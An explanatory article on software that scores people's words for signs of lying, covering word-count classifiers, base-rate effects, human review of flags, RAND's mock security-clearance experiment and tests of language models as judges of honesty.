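# Automated interviewers that look for lies: deception detection from language and the role of human oversight

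## How software interviews people and scores their words

An automated interviewer is software that questions a person by text, by voice or through an on-screen figure. It may follow a fixed script or take its questions from a language model, a system that has learned from very large amounts of text and can hold a conversation. Governments, researchers and firms have built or proposed automated interviewers for security clearances, border crossings and job applications. Some also perform word-based deception detection, which estimates from a statement's wording whether it is a lie, without checking its facts. The US government calls the wider family of methods, which includes the polygraph, credibility assessment.

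Researchers have used computers to count words in true and false statements for half a century. In 1974 Knapp, Hart and Dennis analyzed statements with TEXAN, a mainframe program that counted words without considering context. Most of the word patterns they examined differed between truths and lies in the direction they expected. Hauch (2015), in *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, treats theirs as the first study of its kind.

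*Automatic Detection of Verbal Deception* (Fitzpatrick, Bachenko and Fornaciari, 2015) adopts the psychologist Aldert Vrij's definition of a lie as a deliberate attempt, successful or not and without forewarning, to make someone believe something the speaker considers untrue. An applicant who misremembers the year of a foreign trip has not lied by this definition, but one who deliberately leaves the trip out has, even if every word they say is true. Software that counts words gets little evidence of such an omission.

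### Four parts that need separate evidence

Any system of this kind has an interviewer, an analysis of the answers, a threshold and a human who acts on the result.

An automated interviewer asks questions and records the responses. Derrick and colleagues described a simple example in 2012, the Automated Deception Analysis Machine (ADAM). It asks typed questions from an internal script and logs how long people take to reply and how often they press backspace or delete.

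The analysis turns the record into a score. It may count words, measure delays, or ask a language model to judge the transcript. The software raises a flag when the score exceeds a threshold. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and the choice is as much about policy as engineering. Lowering it reduces false negatives, which are liars who pass as honest, but increases false positives, which are honest people flagged as lying.

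Last, a person does something with the flag, such as refusing the application, asking more questions or ignoring it. (In some designs nobody does, and the flag takes effect by itself.)

Evidence about one part of the system reveals very little about the others. An automated interviewer may ask clear questions and keep people talking, while the analysis of their answers is no better than chance. Even a decent analysis can do great harm if its threshold is badly set.

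### Why lying might change the words

Fitzpatrick and colleagues write that detecting deception from language assumes speakers control their meaning but not their style. Psychologists have offered several reasons why a liar's style should differ from a truthful speaker's.

One reason lying might change a person's language is mental effort. A liar has to invent a scene, keep it consistent with earlier answers and with whatever the interviewer may already know, hold back the truth, and watch how the interviewer reacts. Someone telling the truth mostly has to remember. Newman, Pennebaker, Berry and Richards argued in 2003 that this effort should make a liar's story simpler. Liars should use fewer exclusive words ("but", "except", "without"), which draw distinctions, and more verbs of motion, because plain actions are easy to string together. DePaulo and colleagues pointed out a weakness in this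 argument the same year, which is that some lies are easy to tell and some truths are hard.

Liars may also distance themselves from what they say. Wiener and Mehrabian proposed in 1968 that language reveals how close speakers feel to what they are saying. DePaulo and colleagues built on this, arguing that liars are less invested in their claims, or uneasy about them, and so should say "I" less and talk more about other people. On Ekman's account, the same unease should leak out as negative emotion words.

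A third reason comes from research on memory. According to Johnson and Raye's reality monitoring model (1981), people can tell their memories of real events from things they imagined because the real memories contain more sights, sounds, places and times. Sporer and others applied this idea to other people's stories. If a lie describes an imagined event, it should contain less sensory detail.

*Honesty repeats itself* (Deeb, Vrij and colleagues, 2024) presents a strategic explanation alongside the theories of effort and memory. In this explanation, truth tellers are generally forthcoming, while liars say enough to seem honest and withhold anything that could provide a lead. All three explanations predict that liars will give less detail, so finding less detail does little to show which is right. A liar who knows the prediction can also try to add detail.

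*Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015), which also forms the first half of Hauch's dissertation, is the broadest test of these ideas. It is a meta-analysis that statistically pools 44 studies in which software counted the cues, and it examines 79 cues. Its measure, Hedges's g, is the difference between a cue's average in truths and its average in lies, divided by the typical spread between statements. In the results below, g is positive when truth tellers used more of a cue and negative when liars did.

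| Idea | What the software counted | g | As predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | Variety of content words | 0.48 | Yes |
| Mental effort | Total words | 0.24 | Yes |
| Mental effort | Exclusive words | 0.24 | Yes |
| Mental effort | Number of sentences | −0.33 | No, liars used more |
| Distance | All first-person pronouns | 0.14 | Yes |
| Distance | Third-person pronouns | −0.10 | Yes |
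| Negative feeling | Anger words | −0.27 | Yes |
| Negative feeling | Anxiety words | Not significant | No |
| Sensory detail | Sensory and perceptual words | 0.06 | Barely |
| Sensory detail | Hearing words | 0.17 | Yes |
| Sensory detail | Words for time and place | Not significant | No |
| Uncertainty | Tentative words ("maybe", "seem") | 0.13 | No, truth tellers used more |

The prediction about mental effort had the most support. The prediction that liars would sound less certain failed, and the one about sensory detail had only partial support, possibly because of how the software counts words. Hauch notes that trained human raters, who read words in context, have found differences in details about time and place that software missed.

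The effects are small. Across 1,093 results, the average size of g, ignoring its sign, was 0.26, compared with 0.43 in social psychology at large. If the counts for truths and for lies each follow a bell curve of the same width, a cue with a g of 0.26 would correctly sort about 55% of an even mix of truths and lies, and the best cue in the table would correctly sort about 59%.

Software can of course combine cues, and combinations do better. Skillicorn and Lamb (2013), in *Extending Textual Models of Deception to Interrogation Settings*, report that a four-category word model from Pennebaker's group beat human raters and reached 70% in one experiment. The trouble is that the cues shift with the setting. In Hauch's data the gap in story length was 0.33 for handwritten accounts and only 0.10 for typed ones, which is bad news for interviewers that work by text. It was 0.47 for liars with no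 particular motive to succeed and 0.18 for highly motivated ones, and people who want a clearance or a visa are motivated. (Negative emotion words went the other way, with large gaps among highly motivated liars, but few studies had such participants.)

The verbal signs of lying can also vary by culture. Taylor and colleagues found in 2011 that North African participants used first-person pronouns most when lying, while White British participants used them most when telling the truth. All but four of the 44 studies reviewed by Hauch and her co-authors used English. They were "rather skeptical" that computers are effective lie detectors. Their literature search ended in February 2012, so the review covers none of the language models now in use.

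Later work has not made the counting much more convincing. Deeb and colleagues took interviews with 787 people from eight earlier experiments and compared human coding of details with coding by two programs. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that sorts words into psychological categories, showed the largest gap between truths and lies. This was because LIWC counted every repeated word, which the human coders and the other program did not, and honest people repeated themselves more, mostly in small words such as articles and pronouns. The difference was real, but it mostly reflected repetition rather than the richness of detail LIWC was supposed to measure, and LIWC was not necessarily better than the human coders at sorting honest accounts from false ones.

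### A toy word score

A word-count model is a classifier whose only input is how often each common word occurs. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, call this input word vectors in their experiment on mock clearance interviews. The oldest versions add and subtract word counts. The Pennebaker model, as Skillicorn and Lamb describe it, counts the negative emotion words and motion verbs in a statement, then subtracts the number of first-person singular pronouns and exclusive words. A high score suggests deception, but scores can only be used to rank statements of the same general kind against one another, not to establish that any single one is a lie.

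A logistic model gives each word its own weight and uses a formula to convert the weighted total into a number between 0 and 1. Here is a toy version with four words and invented weights. Each count is per hundred words.

z = 0.4 − 0.3 × "I" − 0.5 × "but" + 0.8 × "afraid" + 0.4 × "go"

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

| Statement | "I" | "but" | "afraid" | "go" | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
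| A | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

The software flags B and C at a threshold of 0.5, but only B at 0.8. Suppose C comes from an honest applicant describing how she left a violent household. Her score is high because the events were frightening and involved movement, and the scoring doesn't check whether they happened.

In a working model, the weights come from training. Developers collect statements known to be true or false, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the lies score high and the truths score low. The developers then test the model on new statements. Its accuracy in use depends on how closely the training statements resemble the ones it will score.

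Interviews are hard for word models because most of these models were developed on free-form text, in which the writer picks every word. In an interview, the question constrains the answer. "Did you…" practically forces an "I" or a "we", and people also copy each other's phrasing without noticing. When Skillicorn and Little applied the Pennebaker model in 2010 to testimony before the Gomery Commission, a Canadian inquiry into alleged corruption, they found that "I" and the exclusive words went up with apparent deception instead of down. They had no independent record of who was lying and compared their ranking with media estimates, so the finding is suggestive at best. Changing the signs on "I" and "but" in the toy model to match this reversal raises statement A's deception score from 0.12 to 0.97.

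Skillicorn and Lamb tried to correct the model by subtracting the influence of each question from its answer. This did not work as they had hoped, because deceptive and truthful people reacted differently to the same words in a question. Prediction improved when they analysed questions and answers together, although they had to infer who had a motive to deceive from sources such as trial outcomes. An automated interviewer with a fixed script uses the same wording for everyone, but one that uses a language model to phrase questions afresh for each person also changes the words people use in their answers. A word-count model that uses only the answers cannot separate the effect of the question's wording from the effect of deception.

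The problem extends beyond interviews. In *Domain-Independent Deception*, Verma, Dershowitz and colleagues (2024) looked at research on fake news, phishing, scams and other forms of deceit, and judged its results "neither generalizable nor reliable". They did find some word patterns common to several datasets, so a general signal of deception may still exist. But this is far from showing that word weights learned from student essays would work at a border post.

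### How well people do without software

Such software is usually compared with unaided people, whose accuracy is usually given as 54%. That figure comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which pooled results from 206 documents covering 24,483 judges and the 4,435 people who tried to deceive them. The judges, who had no training or equipment, assessed strangers in real time and correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths. Guessing would yield 50%, since experimenters ordinarily show equal numbers of lies and truths.

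The lopsidedness is truth bias, which Levine (2014) defines in his truth-default theory as the tendency to presume that another person is honest whether or not they are. Bond and DePaulo's judges called about 57% of statements true when half were true. Lie bias is the opposite tendency, to call most statements false whatever the evidence. Software can have either bias, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't show it. A program that calls every statement a lie scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of truths and lies.

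People may be poor at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs or because the signs are weak. Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested both explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* and, on Hauch's reading, favored weak signs. If people failed because they relied on folklore about averted eyes and fidgeting, software could easily do better by ignoring it. Software can also weigh weak signs more consistently than people do, but it cannot make them stronger.

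### When few interviewees lie

Laboratory accuracy also depends on an even split between liars and truth tellers, which hardly ever occurs outside the laboratory. The share of interviewees who are lying, called the base rate, is presumably low in a clearance programme or at an airport, and usually nobody knows what it is.

If 1% of 10,000 interviewees lie, 100 are liars and 9,900 are honest. This example assumes the software is 80% accurate on both groups, well above the 54% that unaided judges average.

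| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest people | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,060 | 7,940 | 10,000 |

The software flags 2,060 people, and 80 of them are lying. That is 80 / 2,060, or about 4%. The other 96% of flags fall on honest people, and 20 liars walk through. In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of liars that the software flags and f the share of honest people that it flags, then

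share of flags that are correct = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

If the base rate b were 50%, as in a typical experiment, 80% of the same software's flags would be correct. The difference comes only from the share of liars among the people interviewed. At a base rate of 1%, if the software still caught 80% of liars, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.8% of honest people for half of its flags to be correct.

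The toy score also depends on the base rate. Statement B scored 0.86. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, this means an 86% chance of a lie only where half of the statements are lies, as they typically are in training data. Where 1% are lies, the chance is about 6%, so showing an official "86%" would greatly overstate it.

Defenders of such systems can argue that a flag need only prompt a closer look, and that a pool in which 4% are lying is a better place to look than one in which 1% are. That is true, and it is the best case for screening, but it depends entirely on what happens to the 1,980 honest people who were flagged while the closer look goes on. Defenders can also argue, correctly, that people would do worse. At Bond and DePaulo's rates, unaided judges would flag 47 liars and 3,861 honest people, so about 1.2% of the people they flagged would be lying. This is hardly better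 than picking names at random, and no organisation would knowingly screen 10,000 people that way.

### Who a human sees

Institutions commonly answer such numbers with a promise that a human stays in charge. The promise covers very different arrangements. In case-by-case review a person examines and decides every case. In flag-only review a person sees only the cases that the software flags, and the rest go through unseen. With no review, the software's output takes effect directly. Applied to the same 10,000 people:

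| Arrangement | Cases a human sees | Wrongly flagged people a human sees | Missed liars a human sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case review | 10,000 | 1,980 | 20 |
| Flag-only review | 2,060 | 1,980 | 0 |
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Flag-only review cuts the human caseload by almost four-fifths. Reviewers can clear honest people whom the software wrongly flagged, but they never see the cases of the 20 liars it cleared.

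A reviewer who sees a case can still misjudge it. Suppose the reviewer has only the interview, judges with the accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found, and makes errors unrelated to the software's. Of the 1,980 honest people flagged, the reviewer clears about 1,208 and leaves 772 under suspicion. The reviewer also clears about 42 of the 80 flagged liars. The share of flags that are correct rises from 3.9% to 4.6%, but the number of liars who get through rises from 20 to 62. If the reviewer also judged everyone the software had cleared, with the same accuracy, they would catch about 9 of the 20 missed liars but wrongly suspect about 3,089 more honest people. Reviewers are useful when they have evidence that the software did not, such as employment records, a phone call to a referee, or the applicant's own explanation.

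These figures overstate how much a reviewer helps, because they assume the reviewer judges independently of the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It counteracts truth bias, which would incline a reviewer to believe the person and drop the flag. If a reviewer upholds every flag, all 1,980 honest people stay flagged, just as they would without a review, but their files now carry a human signature. Researchers have tested what people do when they may overrule the software.

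## An experiment that counted words in mock clearance interviews

In October 2022 RAND tried word-based deception detection on simulated security clearance interviews, one of the US government's possible uses for it. *Looking for Lies*, by Marek Posard, Christian Johnson, Julia Melin, Emily Ellinger and Hillary Reininger, reports the results. The researchers knew who was lying because they had given the instructions to lie. Their best model only counted common words, and it was right 76% of the time. RAND called such models "promising tools" that could add to existing investigations.

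The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform, sponsored the lie detection study. RAND explains in a later report on personnel vetting that a clearance requires a sponsoring agency, a background investigation and a formal decision on eligibility. The process can take about 81 days, and in-person interviews take up a lot of investigators' time, according to *Sweet Little Lies*, an article from ASIS International, a professional association for security managers. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, aims to reduce the backlog with automation and big data, according to a RAND report on vetting.

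### Lying about Snowden

All 103 participants read a story about Edward Snowden, who leaked classified information from the National Security Agency in 2013. Some read it as a news report and others as a memo with markings for sensitive information. Posard told ASIS International that the team wanted a memorable story that was realistic for the clearance process. The researchers then told 58 people to lie about what they had read and 45 to tell the truth.

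Former FBI agents questioned the participants by video or text chat. They asked people to recall everything that happened, describe sights and sounds, say how they felt while reading, answer a question about time, and add anything they had left out. These open prompts suit a word-count model better than the "Did you…" questions that gave Skillicorn and Lamb trouble.

Amazon's speech recognition service transcribed the video recordings, and people checked the transcripts against the recordings. A working system would probably skip that check to save time, so its model's input would contain transcription errors that were absent from the text given to RAND's models.

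People asked the questions in the study's chats, so it did not test automated interviewing, though one account is ambiguous on this point. *Identifying lies to improve security* (2022), a post on the Catalan government blog Notes de Seguretat, lists among the conclusions that models can detect deception in text chats "without the presence of a human interviewer". But according to the same post, former law enforcement officers interviewed people by videoconference and by chat, in random order. ASIS International also reports that former FBI agents conducted both. The phrase about presence most plausibly means that no interviewer was in the room or on the screen.

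The software in this experiment analyzed interviews but did not conduct them. The chats show that an interviewer can collect usable text without being seen or heard, and the researchers found similar accuracy for chat and video. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to replace the agent with a script. But participants were typing to a person. People may write differently to a program, and the study did not test this.

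### Four ways to score a transcript

The researchers trained four models on the transcripts. The simplest was a word-count model. A related model used word counts from the chat and video transcripts, but ASIS International does not make clear how the two models' inputs differed.

Another model used linguistic stance, the attitude or style that a phrase conveys, such as uncertainty or anger. It sorted words into stance categories and worked from those instead of the individual words. RAND has its own version of DocuScope, a dictionary built for this purpose, and the stance model probably drew on it. *Public policy research applications of DocuScope's linguistic taxonomy* describes RAND's use of the dictionary on survey answers from US special forces and on conspiracy theories on social media. Categories make a model easier to interpret than a list of several hundred word weights does, because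 they yield claims that someone can test elsewhere, such as "liars expressed more uncertainty". According to the chapter, the value of stance also depends on the length of the document, which is a handicap if an interview yields only a page of text.

The metadata model used speaking cadence, the average length of the distinct words a person used, and the fraction of words with more than six letters. Its inputs did not include vocabulary.

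The table compares the four accuracies with a baseline rule that calls everyone a liar. This rule is right 56% of the time because 58 of the 103 participants were lying. The calculations in the last two columns assume that each accuracy figure covers all 103 people, judged once each.

| Method | Accuracy | People judged correctly | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 76% | about 78 | 68–84% |
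| Chat and video word counts | 72% | about 74 | 63–81% |
| Linguistic stance | 64% | about 66 | 55–73% |
| Speech metadata | 63% | about 65 | 54–72% |
| Call everyone a liar | 56% | 58 | n/a |

### How much 103 people can show

The ranges come from the usual formula for the uncertainty of a proportion. For the word-count model it gives

margin = 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 103) ≈ 0.08

or about 8 points either way. Even the bottom of that range is well above 56%, so luck in who happened to take part is a poor explanation for the word-count result. The stance and metadata models are another matter. They beat the call-everyone-a-liar rule by eight people and seven people, and gaps of that size turn up fairly often by chance. The researchers themselves found no statistically significant difference between liars and truth-tellers on the metadata measures. (Notes de Seguretat lists cadence of speech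 among the signs of lying, which this result does not support.)

The gap between 76% and 72% is about four people, too few to rank the top two models. The paper concludes that this class of model does better with more text, and better still with combined data from different interview methods. If the 72% model was the one that combined chat and video, combining them did not help. The conclusion may still be right, since longer transcripts give steadier counts, but those two figures are weak support for it.

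The margin of 8 points is a best case, because it assumes the researchers tested every person with a model that had not been trained on that person's own transcript. Without that separation, a model that uses 102 or more word counts can almost always separate 103 people perfectly, even if a coin toss decided who counted as a liar. Developers can rotate which people they hold out, so that everyone is tested once, or they can hold out a single group. ASIS International's article gives the accuracies but not the method of testing. If RAND's team had held out a single group of a fifth of the participants, the test would have covered about 21 people and the margin would be about 18 points. If each person gave both a video and a chat interview, as Notes de Seguretat's mention of random order suggests, both transcripts would also have to be held out together. Otherwise the model could recognize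 a person's habits of speech instead of signs of lying.

Accuracy alone also doesn't show who was misjudged. The word-count model was 76% accurate, so it misjudged about 25 people. The table shows how differently those errors could be distributed.

| If the 25 errors fell… | Honest people flagged, of 45 | Liars cleared, of 58 |
|---|---|---|
| only on honest people | 25 (56%) | 0 |
| evenly | 11 (24%) | 14 (24%) |
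| only on liars | 0 | 25 (43%) |

An agency would regard the top and bottom rows as two different products. Even in the middle case, only about 3% of flags would be correct if 1% of interviewees were lying, as in the earlier example.

The comparison with people is more favorable to the software. At the average rates that Bond and DePaulo found, unaided judges would have judged 53% of this group correctly. That is less accurate than calling everyone a liar, and 23 percentage points below the word-count model. But this human figure comes from other experiments with other lies. The former FBI agents who had just conducted the interviews were the obvious people to compare with the model, but ASIS International reports no verdicts from them.

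Posard said the study showed that "these tools can work in a controlled environment", and he hoped others would repeat it with more people. They would need about 780 people to reduce the margin of error on the 76% figure to 3 percentage points.

### "I" and "you"

The clearest verbal difference was in pronouns. Truth-tellers said "I" much more often than liars did, while liars said "you" much more often, which the authors interpreted as liars deflecting attention from themselves. These results fit the theory that liars distance themselves from their claims, and the result for "I" agrees with the small average effect in the meta-analysis by Hauch and her co-authors. R&D World described a study of video clips that also found that liars preferred "he" or "she" to "I" or "we".

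RAND acknowledged, though, that other studies had found that deceivers used "you" less, which limits how its own finding can be used. A model trained on RAND's transcripts would learn to treat "you" as suspicious, and would then count the word against honest people in interviews where they use it more than deceivers do.

The interview may explain part of the pronoun gap. The agents asked people what they remembered and how they felt while reading. Honest people would naturally say "I read" and "I felt", while people who had to misreport the story had less real experience to describe in the first person. People also use "you" to address a listener, and the stance model's markers of lying included "look" and "you guys", which people say to a listener they are trying to win over. If the model detected these attempts to persuade, the cue could weaken or disappear when the listener is a program.

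The stance results can be compared with the pooled findings of Hauch and her co-authors, although the categories do not match exactly because the two teams used different dictionaries.

| Kind of language | More common in RAND's interviews among | Pooled earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| First person | Truth-tellers | Truth-tellers |
| Uncertainty ("maybe") | Liars | Truth-tellers |
| Anger | Truth-tellers | Liars |
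| Time and date | Truth-tellers | No significant difference |

The findings conflict in two of the four rows. RAND's researchers regarded uncertainty as a particularly good test of the idea that lying strains the mind, and their data supported that idea. But in the clips that R&D World described, liars used phrases that expressed certainty. The findings on anger may conflict because the agents asked people how they felt while reading about a man who leaked state secrets, and a sincere answer could well be angry.

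The liars in RAND's experiment also tended to talk about the past with phrases such as "used to" and to hedge with "it seems", while truth-tellers referred more to common authorities and to language itself. With this many categories and this few people, some differences will appear by chance, even if it is easy to invent a reason for each. Only testing a new group of interviewees can show which ones recur.

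### Men, women and male interviewers

About equal numbers of men and women took part, and the signs of lying differed between them. Men said "I" less when lying than when telling the truth. Women were more likely to call Snowden a "man", and the authors suggested that his gender was more salient to women. This second difference concerns the story, but a word-count model cannot detect that. If "man" happens to be more common among the liars in the training data, the model counts it as evidence of lying.

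The model trained on everyone was 76% accurate. When the researchers took gender into account in training, accuracy was higher for men. ASIS International doesn't give separate figures for men and women. With only about 51 people in each half of the sample, two accuracies near 76% would have to differ by 16 or 17 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The finding is a reason to check for unequal accuracy in any larger trial, but it doesn't establish that women's lies are harder to detect.

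All the interviewers were men, so only the women in the study spoke to someone of the opposite sex. The design therefore cannot separate how women lie from how people lie to someone of the opposite sex, a question the researchers raised. The setup resembles real practice, since most clearance investigators are men and about a quarter of applicants are women. But if an agency trained a model on past applicants, about three-quarters of the transcripts would come from men, and the weight on "I" would mostly reflect how men use it. An honest woman who says "I" less often than an honest man would then start with a worse score.

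The researchers recommended validating any such model for bias by race, gender and age. Another RAND report from that year, *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* (Piquado, Beaghley and colleagues, 2022), urged the government to make oversight bodies aware that algorithms can reflect the biases of the teams behind them and of society. It also called for an independent review of a subset of applications to determine whether racial bias had affected the outcomes. Validating the lie detector would need a similar check, with known liars and known truth-tellers in every group. Splitting the 103 participants by race, gender and age would leave a handful in each group.

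### From one story to a whole life

Every participant in the experiment talked about the same story, and the researchers told some of them to lie about it. RAND therefore trained its models on interviews with people who either lied about the main subject or did not lie at all. A clearance interview covers education, foreign contacts and possible disloyalty. A dishonest applicant may answer nearly everything truthfully and lie once, about a debt or a cousin, which would hardly change the word counts for an hour of talk.

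The participants also had a different motive from people in real clearance interviews, because they had no clearance to lose. The meta-analysis by Hauch and her co-authors found a smaller gap in story length between liars and truth-tellers when the liars were highly motivated.

Polygraph research has found a similar gap between investigating one event and screening a person. The JASONs, a group of scientists who advise the US government, judged that the polygraph can tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance" when the questions concern a specific incident, but that it is not useful for screening, according to a summary of their report by the Federation of American Scientists (2021). Word counts may fail in different ways, but RAND's experiment was much closer to an inquiry into one incident than to the screening its sponsor was concerned with.

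### A chat first, then an investigator

Posard wanted to add to the existing system, not scrap it. He told ASIS International that a chat or video interview could collect a first set of answers, software would analyze them, and a human investigator would follow up on whatever it flagged. The report similarly recommends that the government test word-count models on interview data, explore chat and video as alternatives to in-person interviews, and use machine learning to assist human investigators, never to replace them. According to Notes de Seguretat, the researchers want both because people and models can each be biased, so each needs a check.

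The proposal leaves open whether investigators would interview every applicant or only those who are flagged, and this affects how much of a check they provide. Following up only on flags would be flag-only review, which would have missed 14 of the 58 liars in the experiment if errors were spread evenly. Posard also spoke of combining the chat with "the interview itself", which suggests that every applicant might still meet an investigator. That would be case-by-case review, and it would save much less time because the savings come from skipping interviews.

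The investigator would also need to know what to ask about. A word-count model gives one score for a whole transcript, so it can rank an applicant as suspicious but cannot identify, say, the answer about foreign travel as the likely lie. To direct a follow-up, the software would have to score each answer separately, on far fewer words, and the researchers thought these models do better with more text. No agent in the experiment received a flag and questioned the interviewee again to check it, so the 76% is the accuracy of the software alone, and the benefit of human follow-up remains a guess.

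## Experiments with language models as judges of honesty

A word-count model gives "I never said she took it" and "she never said I took it" the same score, because the two sentences contain the same words. A language model processes words in order and in context, which is a good reason to expect it to judge honesty better. In some experiments it has judged honesty better, mostly when the statements resembled those in its training data.

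Developers can use a language model to judge honesty in two ways. They can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on statements labeled true or false. Or they can show a general model a statement and ask whether the writer is lying. The second method needs no labeled examples, and anyone with a chatbot can use it. But the developer has no training data to inspect and, if the model answers only "truthful" or "deceptive", no threshold to set.

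### Fine-tuning on known truths and lies

Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two sizes of FLAN-T5, a freely available model from Google. They used 9,646 English statements from three existing collections. The first contained sincere and insincere opinions on topics such as abortion, the second contained stories about events in the writers' lives and invented stories about similar events, and the third contained real and made-up plans, such as taking a daughter swimming.

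The researchers split each collection into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until they had tested on every part. Each person in the opinion collection had written five opinions, so the researchers kept all five together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the model could have gained accuracy by recognizing a person's writing habits, which was also a risk in RAND's experiment.

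They then trained the model on all three collections together, and separately on two collections to test it on the third. The table gives the results for the larger FLAN-T5 and for a word-count model that the team trained for comparison.

| Statements | Word counts, trained on the same kind | FLAN-T5, trained on the same kind | FLAN-T5, trained on all three kinds | FLAN-T5, trained only on the other two kinds |
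|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 76% | 83% | 83% | 49% |
| Memories | 58% | 81% | 80% | 54% |
| Plans | 67% | 72% | 72% | 56% |

The language model beat the word counts by 6 percentage points on opinions, 4 on plans and 23 on memories. The researchers think the gain on memories was so large because those stories were more complex and longer, averaging 255 words against 50 to 60 for the other statements. This is encouraging for interviews, which also produce long accounts of past events.

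In that collection, however, the model may have learned to recognize fiction rather than lies. Sap and colleagues had built it from stories that people wrote from memory or from imagination. Someone who makes up a story because a researcher asked for one may not be trying to deceive anyone, and by Vrij's definition such a story is not a lie.

When the model had trained only on the other two kinds of statement, its accuracy fell to between 49% and 56%. The researchers call this chance level, but what the model learned from the other statements probably did help slightly with the memories. It judged 5,506 of them with 54% accuracy, and the margin of error is about 1.3 points. Bond and DePaulo's unaided judges were about as accurate.

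### When the signs of lying reverse

Before training the model, Loconte and colleagues measured 26 wording features in each collection, based on theories about mental effort, distance, memory and the use of checkable details. Several differences between truths and lies changed direction from one collection to the next.

| Feature | Opinions | Memories | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | Truths longer (67 words against 51) | Truths longer (270 against 241) | Lies longer (54 against 47) |
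| Concrete words | More in lies | More in truths | More in truths |
| References to oneself | More in truths | More in lies | More in lies |
| Words about thinking | More in truths | More in lies | More in lies |

The researchers have plausible explanations. People who sincerely hold a view on abortion weigh abstract considerations, which are hard to fake, so insincere writers fall back on concrete ones. The opposite holds for plans, because someone who is going swimming on Saturday can say when and where, while someone who isn't gives reasons for going. Liars may also over-prepare a false plan, which would make it longer.

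A model trained on memories and plans would tend to treat concrete words as a sign of honesty and the word "I" as a sign of lying. Both patterns are reversed for opinions, which is where the transferred model did worst.

Training the larger model on all three collections avoided this problem and gave 79% accuracy overall, while the smaller FLAN-T5 model reached 75%. The larger model may have learned a separate set of rules for each kind of statement rather than a general sign of lying, since an opinion about abortion is easy to tell from a story about a concert. Loconte and colleagues conclude that language models still need examples from a domain before they can classify its lies.

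This requirement would be hard to meet for an automated interviewer, because a clearance interview might cover an old job, a planned trip and the applicant's attitude to a foreign government within a few minutes. Based on this evidence, the developers would need examples of known truths and known lies about each topic.

The researchers also compared the model's correct and incorrect verdicts. Among the statements it classified correctly, truths and lies differed most consistently in length, complexity and analytical style. Among those it misclassified, truths and lies barely differed, which suggests that the model mistook lies for truths when they were written like truths, and vice versa. An honest applicant who describes past events briefly and plainly is therefore probably at greater risk of a false positive than a talkative one.

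### Lies inside mostly true accounts

Each statement in these tests had a single label, true or false. People who lie in real interviews have good reason to mix truth and falsehood. *Deception and Cognitive Load* (2016) argues that the easiest way to tell most lies is to stay as close as possible to the truth. In a study it describes of accounts of a driving exam, many participants later admitted that they had built their stories from memories of their own driving lessons.

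Researchers call a falsehood within an otherwise true account an embedded lie. *Cues to deception* (2023), an experiment with Italian speakers, compared truthful accounts with embedded lies and with outright lies. The truthful accounts differed less from the embedded lies than from the outright lies. Of the four cues in the experiment, only the number of complications was linked to honesty. Complications are details that make a story less simple than it needs to be, and truth-tellers reported more of them than outright liars did.

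A rough calculation shows how quickly the signal fades. If the true parts of a dishonest account read like any other truth, then

gap for the whole account = share of the account that is false × gap for a completely false account

The average cue in the meta-analysis by Hauch and her co-authors showed a gap of 0.26 standard deviations between truths and lies, enough to classify about 55% of accounts correctly when half are lies. If only a third of each dishonest account is false, the gap shrinks to about 0.09 and accuracy falls to 52%. If only a tenth is false, accuracy falls to 50.5%.

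*Opportunities and Challenges of Automated Verbal Deception Detection* (Loconte, 2026) devotes a chapter to embedded lies. Participants chose an event, told the truth about it and then lied about it, and the task had a separate step for the embedded lies. This design is closer to a clearance interview than RAND's experiment was, because a dishonest applicant may lie about only one thing. It is also closer to what an investigator needs, because researchers who know which part of an account is false can test whether software finds that part.

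A language model could in principle find an embedded lie by comparing answers for contradictions, which a word-count model cannot do. But tests on isolated statements of 50 or 60 words give it few answers to compare.

### Asking a general model for a verdict

In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and language models. The people were right 50% to 53% of the time and called 59% to 64% of the statements true. The models called 67% to 99% of them true, depending on the prompt.

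*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) breaks down the models' results by prompt. The figures combine results from GPT-3.5, Google's Bard, and ChatSonic, which ran on GPT-4.

| Prompt | Lies identified | Truths identified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the writer was lying or telling the truth | 1% | 99.8% | 51% |
| Warns that the text might be deceptive | 5% | 99% | 53% |
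| States that half of the texts are deceptive | 45% | 78% | 61% |

With the first prompt, the models called almost everything true. The third prompt raised overall accuracy by about ten points, so the models had some ability to tell truths from lies, which their truth bias had hidden. But an agency cannot give the same hint, because it does not know how many applicants are lying.

Barkett and colleagues then used the three prompts to test eight models, most of them newer, on 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained to work through intermediate steps before answering, had the best result. With the prompt that warned of possible deception, it identified 75% of the fake reviews and 74% of the genuine ones. Its overall accuracy of 74.5% is close to RAND's 76%, though a fake hotel review has little in common with a clearance interview.

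This result probably overstates o3's accuracy. It was the best of 24 combinations of model and prompt, and o3 scored 67% with each of the other two prompts. The reviews also come from a collection published in 2011, so they may have been in the models' training data. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but believe the effect was negligible.

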